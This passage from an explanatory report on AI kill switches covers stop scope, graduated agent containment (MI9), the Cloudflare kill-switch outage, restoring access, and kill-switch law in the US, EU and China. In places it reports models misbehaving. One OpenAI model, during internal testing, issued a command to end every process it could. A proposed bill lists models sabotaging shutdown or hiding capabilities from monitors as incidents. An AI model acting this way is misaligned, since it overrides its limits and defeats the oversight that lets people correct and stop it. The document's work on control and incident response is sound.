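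If staff have to pause the whole model, 30 minutes is too short. The service in the earlier illustration has 100 false alarms a day. If three people investigated each one for the full half-hour and failed to clear 5% in time, they would spend 150 person-hours a day on false alarms and still pause the model five times a day. These figures are invented. A provider could raise its threshold for a top-priority alert, but then it would miss more real incidents. An attacker could also cause an outage by producing alerts that are hard to disprove.

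Privacy also makes alerts harder to investigate. OpenAI's staff can read everything in a training run, but on a public service they would have to read customers' conversations, and some customers have arranged for the provider not to keep them. Without those records, staff might rarely be able to show that an alert was false.

A public service could still use the deadline to widen a stop. The system would pause the suspicious session immediately. If nobody found an innocent explanation within 30 minutes, staff would pause either the user's other sessions or the tool involved, depending on the alert. The person in command would then decide whether to go further. This would keep the most useful part of OpenAI's rule, that uncertainty isn't a reason to carry on.

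### Restricting an agent before ending it

Responders can also choose how much an agent may still do after they intervene. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), most of whom work on model risk at the bank Barclays, propose four levels of containment for a single agent. Their main worry is that ending an agent abruptly can itself do damage. For instance, a trading agent stopped halfway through a series of trades might leave the bank exposed to losses that the remaining trades would have covered.

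1. **Closer monitoring.** The agent continues to work, but the system records more and a person has to approve high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention.** The agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. **Tool restriction.** The agent loses certain tools or gets safer versions, such as permission to read a database but not to change it.
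4. **Execution isolation.** The agent moves to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic answers but have no effect outside.

The system chooses a level based on the type of violation and the agent's risk rating, so it doesn't have to start at the lowest level. In one example, a trading agent is monitored more closely when it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations. It loses access to tools if it tries to trade something it isn't authorised to trade, and is isolated if its position exceeds 150% of the limit. The system can terminate an agent for critical violations, but only after the other levels have failed. It may also have to restrict an agent's sub-agents, so that the agent can't get around the restriction by delegating to them.

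This seems a good way to handle half-finished jobs. In the interrupted flight rebooking described earlier, Level 2 would let the agent buy the new ticket. Level 2 would be a poor choice for a hijacked agent, because its current task may be the attack.

Isolation would also cause trouble on a public service. A traveller whose agent was receiving simulated answers might believe she had booked a hotel room. The operator would have to tell her that the booking wasn't real, but the same notice would warn a user who was deliberately misusing the agent.

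The evidence for MI9 is thin. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,033 scenarios generated by a language model, and a language model also scored the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of the violations but blocked about 58% of attempts while they were happening, so an operator would often learn of a violation without having prevented it. The two existing monitoring set-ups in the comparison blocked only 12% and 2%. Wang and colleagues did not test MI9 with live agents or compare its four levels with simply ending the session.

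MI9 is also designed to let work continue. The part that checks sequences of actions can miss a violation if records arrive too late, but Wang and colleagues designed it never to halt a legitimate workflow by mistake. They think a wrongful halt is often the worse error. That may be true for a trading desk in normal conditions, but it is a risky assumption for an agent that can delete a company's files.

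### When the kill switch causes the outage

All these controls are software, so they can have bugs. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, caused an outage by using a kill switch on something that didn't affect customers.

Cloudflare was trying to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. It began gradually rolling out a change that raised the amount of each web request its firewall could examine from 128 KB to 1 MB (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool then, so they decided to turn off its test rules with a kill switch.

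Cloudflare had used this switch several times before, and its engineers followed the written procedure for it. But nobody had applied it to a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, and later code failed when it tried to read the skipped rule's results, which didn't exist. Websites then returned an error instead of a page.

The kill switch used a system that sends changes to Cloudflare's entire network within seconds, without a gradual rollout:

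| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change goes out and errors begin |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Cloudflare starts to reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

The Cloudflare outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. They were all on an older version of its software and used a particular set of firewall rules. The bug had been in the old code for many years. The error didn't occur in the newer version, which was written in a programming language that prevents this type of mistake. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) discusses the switch under the heading "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

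When an engineer uses a per-session kill switch to stop one session, the command might crash the software that serves everyone. The scope the engineer selects is only the intended scope, because the command may pass through every machine in the network.

A provider needs to test its kill switches systematically, even if it occasionally uses them. A provider with the seven scopes listed at the start and five kinds of work (text, voice, tool calls, queued jobs and sub-agents) has 35 combinations to test. Cloudflare's switch failed on a combination that nobody had tried. A provider can rehearse each combination on a test customer in the live system, and should check afterwards that the right session stopped, that others continued and that staff can reverse the stop.

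Gradual rollout is harder to use in an emergency, when a switch is supposed to act quickly. Cloudflare's alerts led it to declare an incident three minutes after the change. If it had first sent the change to a representative 1% of its network and waited those three minutes, the error would have affected roughly 0.28% of traffic instead of 28%, assuming the alerts still worked at that scale. A three-minute delay would have been trivial for turning off a testing tool, but it could be serious for stopping an agent that is deleting data.

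For a per-session stop, the provider can often avoid this choice by sending the command only to the machines that handle the session. A bug in the switch would affect only the other users on those machines. A per-user block has to reach every gateway the user might try, so it carries more risk. The provider could apply it immediately where the user is active and extend it to the other gateways in stages.

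Cloudflare was already working on gradual rollout for this kind of change after a longer outage on November 18, but hadn't finished. It later made the work its top priority under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small" (Cloudflare, 2025). It also plans to make its software return to a known good state, or let traffic through unchecked, when it receives a faulty configuration.

Restoring an earlier configuration is reasonable for most websites but could defeat a kill switch. If a provider's gateway returned to yesterday's configuration, a user whom staff blocked this morning would regain access. Providers therefore need to store the list of active stops separately from the rest of the configuration, so that engineers can undo a faulty change without lifting those stops.

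### Bringing users back

Who should lift a stop depends partly on who was under suspicion. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session because the agent may have misunderstood its instructions, the user can judge well whether the agent is doing what was asked. If the provider suspects the user of misuse, the user can't have the final word. SANS's *NewsBites* reported that after the Asana bug, Asana reset every connection to the server and users had to reconnect by hand. Asana therefore decided when the connector was safe to offer again, but left each customer to decide when to trust it enough to reconnect.

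When a provider has paused a whole model, it should test the repair against the original failure. OpenAI had paused internal access to its long-running model after incidents such as the one with the split token. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. A replay can't reproduce an incident exactly, because the model may act differently each time.

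One of the missed actions was a command to end every process the model had permission to end. It timed out before it could run. "Low severity" may be a fair rating in an isolated research environment, but on a machine shared with customers, the same command could have interrupted their work. A provider that tests a model internally has to grade the failures again before restoring public access.

A provider also doesn't have to restore access for everyone at once. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed each workload separately. It prioritized safety and alignment work when moving workloads to more secure environments. On August 18, a significant number of workloads were still waiting.

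A public service could similarly bring back plain conversation before agents with tools, starting with a small share of users in case the repair fails. Customers such as hospitals may have a good claim to return early, but they would also suffer most if the problem came back. They might be better off with an older model until the repair has worked for other users for a few days. Before any agent restarts, its operator should check for outdated jobs. Otherwise, an agent that resumes after a day might buy a flight at a price its user would no longer accept.

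Bystanders need to know why their service stopped. Asana handled this badly at first. Its status page described the connector as "undergoing maintenance" from June 5 and mentioned a bug only on June 16, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). Asana also notified potentially affected customers on June 16, 12 days after it had found the bug. Until then, customers who read about maintenance had no reason to check whether their data had leaked. UpGuard called Asana's transparency commendable, which seems too favorable. Asana might have wanted to avoid drawing attackers to the bug, but it had already turned the server off.

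An automatic message can add to the harm by blaming users who did nothing wrong. In *API Access Revoked*, a post on Asana's forum, Ngoroth describes building an agent that used the connector and getting an error message that Asana had revoked the user's access "due to unusual activity". Another forum member assumed that the problem was specific to the account. Someone from Asana then apologised and explained that the company was investigating a technical issue with the server. The exchange is undated, so it may not concern the June 2025 bug. But any provider that carries out a wider stop with its tools for banning users could send the same false accusation to thousands of people.

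Asana did better after Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025 also disrupted its connector. Asana (2025) published a short account of the cause and times, with an estimate that about 100 users had received errors or couldn't reach the server. A provider often won't know that much during the first hour of an incident, but it can still tell bystanders that they did nothing wrong, which functions are off, whether jobs they had already started may still be running, and when to expect the next update.

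## What do laws and contracts say about scope, notice and appeal?

A provider that cuts off a user usually relies on its own terms of service. Some laws add duties, and a few of these concern individual users. A person who loses access will want to know whether the stop had to include them, whether anyone owes them an explanation, and where they can complain.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

One US bill would make some narrow switches compulsory. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9917. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to:

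- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output;
- end users' access to the model;
- suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the department considers risky;
- shut the model down.

A company would have to be able to suspend a user even over a suspected breach of its terms of service. The bill doesn't define "use pattern", which could plausibly cover a jailbreak technique. The company would then need a classifier that recognises the technique whoever uses it. The list doesn't include stopping a single session, revoking an agent's credentials or cancelling jobs it has queued. A company could therefore meet the standard and still be unable to stop the 6 p.m. hotel booking in the earlier example.

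*Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a graduated response that runs from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, but the bill only requires the department to consider a graduated framework when it writes its rules. The possible measures include throttling, disabling one capability, and moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The last measure would help bystanders most, but it is optional. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

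The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, and it and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A large operator that builds its product on another company's model could meet this test too. The bill is less clear about new models. If the revenue has to come from the particular model, a model released this June would not be covered until next year at the earliest, because it earned nothing last year. The department could fix this when it updates the definitions, which it must do annually.

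### When the government could order a stop

The department could issue an emergency order only after it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
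- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The company loses control, meaning that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Loss of control has no minimum amount of harm, so read literally, it might include a booking agent that ignores its instructions and buys business-class tickets. The main safeguard against overreaction is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". That wording doesn't mention how many people would lose service. The text doesn't clearly require anyone to consider bystanders, though the department might do so anyway, or a court might require it to.

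The bill may not cover the incident that its supporters cite most. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, whereas the Hugging Face breach began inside one of OpenAI's tests and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Timing may explain the mismatch, since a draft of the bill is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Supporters could argue that the breach is still covered, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached another company's servers have left that environment. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it.

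### Who could object

Suppose the department orders a company at noon on a Monday to switch off a model. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the department to reconsider. The department then has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request fails. Asking doesn't suspend the order, so the model could be off for a week before the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, but it doesn't prevent the court from suspending the order before it decides.

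Users have no such right. The company must, where practicable, notify each operator or user, including bystanders, of the order and how it might affect them. But it doesn't have to give reasons, and a user whom the department has wrongly identified would have to persuade the company to object or look for a remedy outside the bill. The duty to notify applies only to government orders, so the bill wouldn't require the company to tell anyone if it used the same switch on its own initiative.

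The penalties are up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Those provisions include the duty to notify users, so a company that failed to notify them could in principle face the higher fine. Minor violations don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days.

Companies face no penalty for suspending more use than necessary, so a company that had to suspend a use pattern it couldn't isolate would have a strong reason to switch off the model for everyone. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it couldn't identify foreign users. Requiring the company to explain why a narrower stop was impossible would help a little.

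AI-safety groups praised the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. One of their leaders, Brendan Steinhauser, said no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the concern that businesses could lose models they depend on.

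The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it. He will be in a better position to promote it next year because his party elected him to its fourth-ranking House post on November 18.

### The EU's stop button

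The EU AI Act says high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must be stoppable, though companies don't have to comply yet. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets human overseers "interrupt the system through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular situation.

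The meaning of "the system" is unclear when many customers share one. Suppose 50 employers use the same hosted hiring tool. The article gives these powers to the people who oversee the tool for the business using it, so the sensible reading is that one employer can halt its own use without stopping the other 49. Overriding a single output affects only one applicant, but it isn't quite a per-session kill switch because the tool can still process that applicant's file again.

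The European Union postponed the stop-button duty in July 2026. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An ordinary chatbot or travel assistant probably isn't high-risk, so the duty wouldn't apply to it.

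Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind behind such chatbots. The Commission may also request other measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU. These could include a narrow restriction, such as disabling one feature, but Article 93 itself does not require the Commission to try that first. The Commission's AI Office may discuss the matter with the provider beforehand. According to ComplexDiscovery, the AI Office's full enforcement role began on August 2, 2026, despite the delay for high-risk systems.

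The July amendment also made the AI Office the sole enforcer for most AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, as is the case with ChatGPT. Before formally finding a violation, the Office must give the company its preliminary findings, and the company has a right to see the file. The Office must then publish its decision, so users can at least learn what happened. If the company doesn't take corrective action, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

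This is much fairer to the company than an order that takes effect before anyone hears its objections, but it would be much too slow to stop an agent that is deleting files. Neither procedure gives users a formal role in deciding how wide the stop should be, although people can complain to the authorities about a violation.

### Reasons and complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives more protection to people who lose an account. A hosting service, which stores information for its users, must give specific reasons if it suspends someone for illegal content or for breaking its terms. An online platform, which also spreads users' content to the public, must give the user at least six months to complain, free of charge, and can't leave the decision entirely to software. Smaller companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

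The DSA also requires platforms to suspend a user in one narrow case, when the user frequently posts manifestly illegal content. The suspension must follow a warning and last for a reasonable period.

The rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) suit social networks better than chatbots, because a private conversation with a model doesn't reach the public. Anthropic publishes DSA reports for only "certain features of Claude.ai". A feature that lets people publish their conversations is more likely to count as a platform than the chat itself. The rules seem to fit a business that uses a model through an API even less well.

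On August 31, 2026, the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot to be designated a very large online search engine, which subjects it to stricter rules under the Digital Services Act (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*).

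ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may not give banned users a right to complain. The extra duties it brings mostly concern assessing and reducing risks to society, whereas the complaint rules apply to online platforms. A service could be both a search engine and a platform, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many open questions to be settled only as the Commission supervises OpenAI. Either way, services under the DSA must enforce their terms proportionately, which might help a company that loses all its accounts over one employee's conduct.

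### China's rule on individual users

China has the most direct requirement for a per-user stop. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a provider discovers that someone is using its service for illegal activity, it must take measures such as warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or terminating the service to that user. It must also keep records and report the user to the authorities.

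The measures target the user concerned and range from a warning to termination, so the provider can match the response to the offence. Providers must also offer a safe, stable and continuous service, which on paper gives other users some protection. They must provide an accessible complaints channel, with published procedures and time limits for a response. A wrongly suspended user could presumably use this channel, although it isn't specifically for appeals.

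The duty to report makes a mistaken stop more serious, because the user may face consequences beyond losing an account. It also gives the provider a reason to identify its users. Because "illegal activity" under Chinese law includes some political speech, a precise switch can make censorship easier as well as safety measures less disruptive. This is an argument for limiting both the grounds for a stop and its scope.

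### What the providers' terms allow

Outside these rules, a user mostly has only the rights the contract gives. In late 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms allowed it to suspend or terminate access without notice if it believed a user had broken them. The user would then get no subscription refund, and Anthropic could delete the account's data. OpenAI's terms at the time allowed it to suspend or terminate an account for a breach, to comply with the law, or because the person's use could cause harm. OpenAI promised advance notice before closing an inactive free account, but not before these suspensions or terminations. Payments were non-refundable unless the law required a refund, and OpenAI made no general promise that a banned user could first download their conversations.

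Both companies revise their terms fairly often, so a customer should check which version applies. Local consumer law can also override those terms.

Business customers got slightly better terms. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 allowed it to suspend "any portion or all" of the service, for example if one of a customer's users broke the rules. That wording permitted a narrow stop but also let Anthropic suspend everyone. Anthropic promised reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the problem was fixed, but it accepted no liability for data or profits that the customer lost in the meantime.

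Anthropic lists warnings, suspension and termination among its possible responses to a violation, and banned users can appeal. The company reviews its own bans, so the value of an appeal depends on how good that review is. An appeal doesn't restore access while it is pending. For a company like Belo, a copy of its data during the dispute might have been more useful than a refund.

### Ending an agent's authority by contract

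A contract can also determine what happens to an agent's promises after somebody stops it. Switching off an agent doesn't necessarily end its owner's legal obligations. At common law, a business that has presented someone as its agent may still be bound after it withdraws the agent's authority, if the other side acts in good faith and doesn't know about the withdrawal. In an English case from 1879, a trader could still hold a man liable for his wife's purchases because the trader didn't know that the man's insanity had ended her authority to buy on his behalf.

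In *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal from November, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to AI agents. They would register each agent under a legally responsible person and attach contracts that software can check. Before each act, a gate would check whether the agent still has authority. The parties would agree in advance what ends that authority, such as a breach, an instruction from the responsible person, or the agent copying itself without permission. Revocation would cancel every credential derived from the agent's own, including those of its sub-agents.

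Suppose the travel company revokes its booking agent's authority at 12:00, but the notice doesn't reach a hotel until 12:02. The hotel accepts a booking from the agent at 12:01, and its gate refuses the next one after the notice arrives. The travel company may still be bound by the 12:01 booking. Under the proposal, timestamps would record when the authority ended and when the hotel received the notice, and the contract would assign any loss from the time in between. If the hotel were offline, the delay would last at most until the agent's credential expired.

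If shutting the agent down completely would cause significant loss, the contract could narrow its authority instead. For example, the booking agent might lose the power to make new reservations but keep the power to change or cancel existing ones, so a traveller halfway through a rebooking would be less likely to end up without a ticket. The parties would agree to this before anything went wrong, when they could still negotiate calmly.

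Terms agreed in advance can also delay revocation. A contract may give a party time to correct a breach, and Blycha and colleagues would have the system enforce that period before revocation takes effect. A week is reasonable for correcting a late payment, but even an hour could be far too long if an agent has been hijacked. They allow contracts to omit this period for some triggers, so the drafter has to foresee which breaches are emergencies.

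The proposal also works only among parties that use the system. A notice in the registry wouldn't bind an outsider unless legislation made it binding, and a copied agent could still deal with anyone who doesn't check the registry. Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing as an open question. Their scheme is best understood as a legal counterpart to the fences described earlier, because it addresses who pays when a fence fails to block an action.

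### Required, permitted and missing

The table compares the rules by what they would do for someone on a shared service.

| Rule | Does it require a narrow stop? | What can the stopped user expect? | What protects bystanders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | It requires the ability to suspend one account, user or use pattern; an order may be wider | Notice of a government order where practicable; no appeal | The same notice, and perhaps proportionality |
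| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | It requires a stop for a high-risk system and a way to override single outputs | No appeal under this article | The system must halt in a safe state |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | It permits one | No role in the procedure | Nothing specific |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, for users of platforms who frequently post manifestly illegal content | Reasons from hosts; complaints to platforms | Proportionate enforcement of terms |
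| China's generative AI measures | Yes, against users who break the law | A complaint channel | A duty to keep the service stable |
| Providers' terms | They permit one | An appeal to the provider; notice is not guaranteed | Very little |
| Contractual revocation (a proposal) | It permits one if the parties agree | Whatever the contract provides | Notice to other parties in the system |

The US bill would create a duty to have a narrow switch, but its proportionality rule would only partly create a duty to use it. The Chinese rule and the DSA's suspension rule require action against an individual, but they don't clearly forbid a provider from stopping other users too when it can't isolate that person. None of these rules gives bystanders a specific right to compensation for a stop that was wider than necessary.

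Lawsuits may push providers toward wider stops. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A company that loses such a case could owe a great deal for having stopped too little, but it may owe its customers nothing for overly broad suspensions if its contracts exclude that liability.

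A large customer, such as a hospital group or a bank, could negotiate a contract that limits a suspension to the users involved where the provider can identify them, requires the provider to give a reason within a few hours, and keeps the customer's data available for export. The provider would still need an exception for emergencies and government orders. Small operators that accept standard terms online lack this bargaining power, and so do their users, who usually have no contract with the provider.
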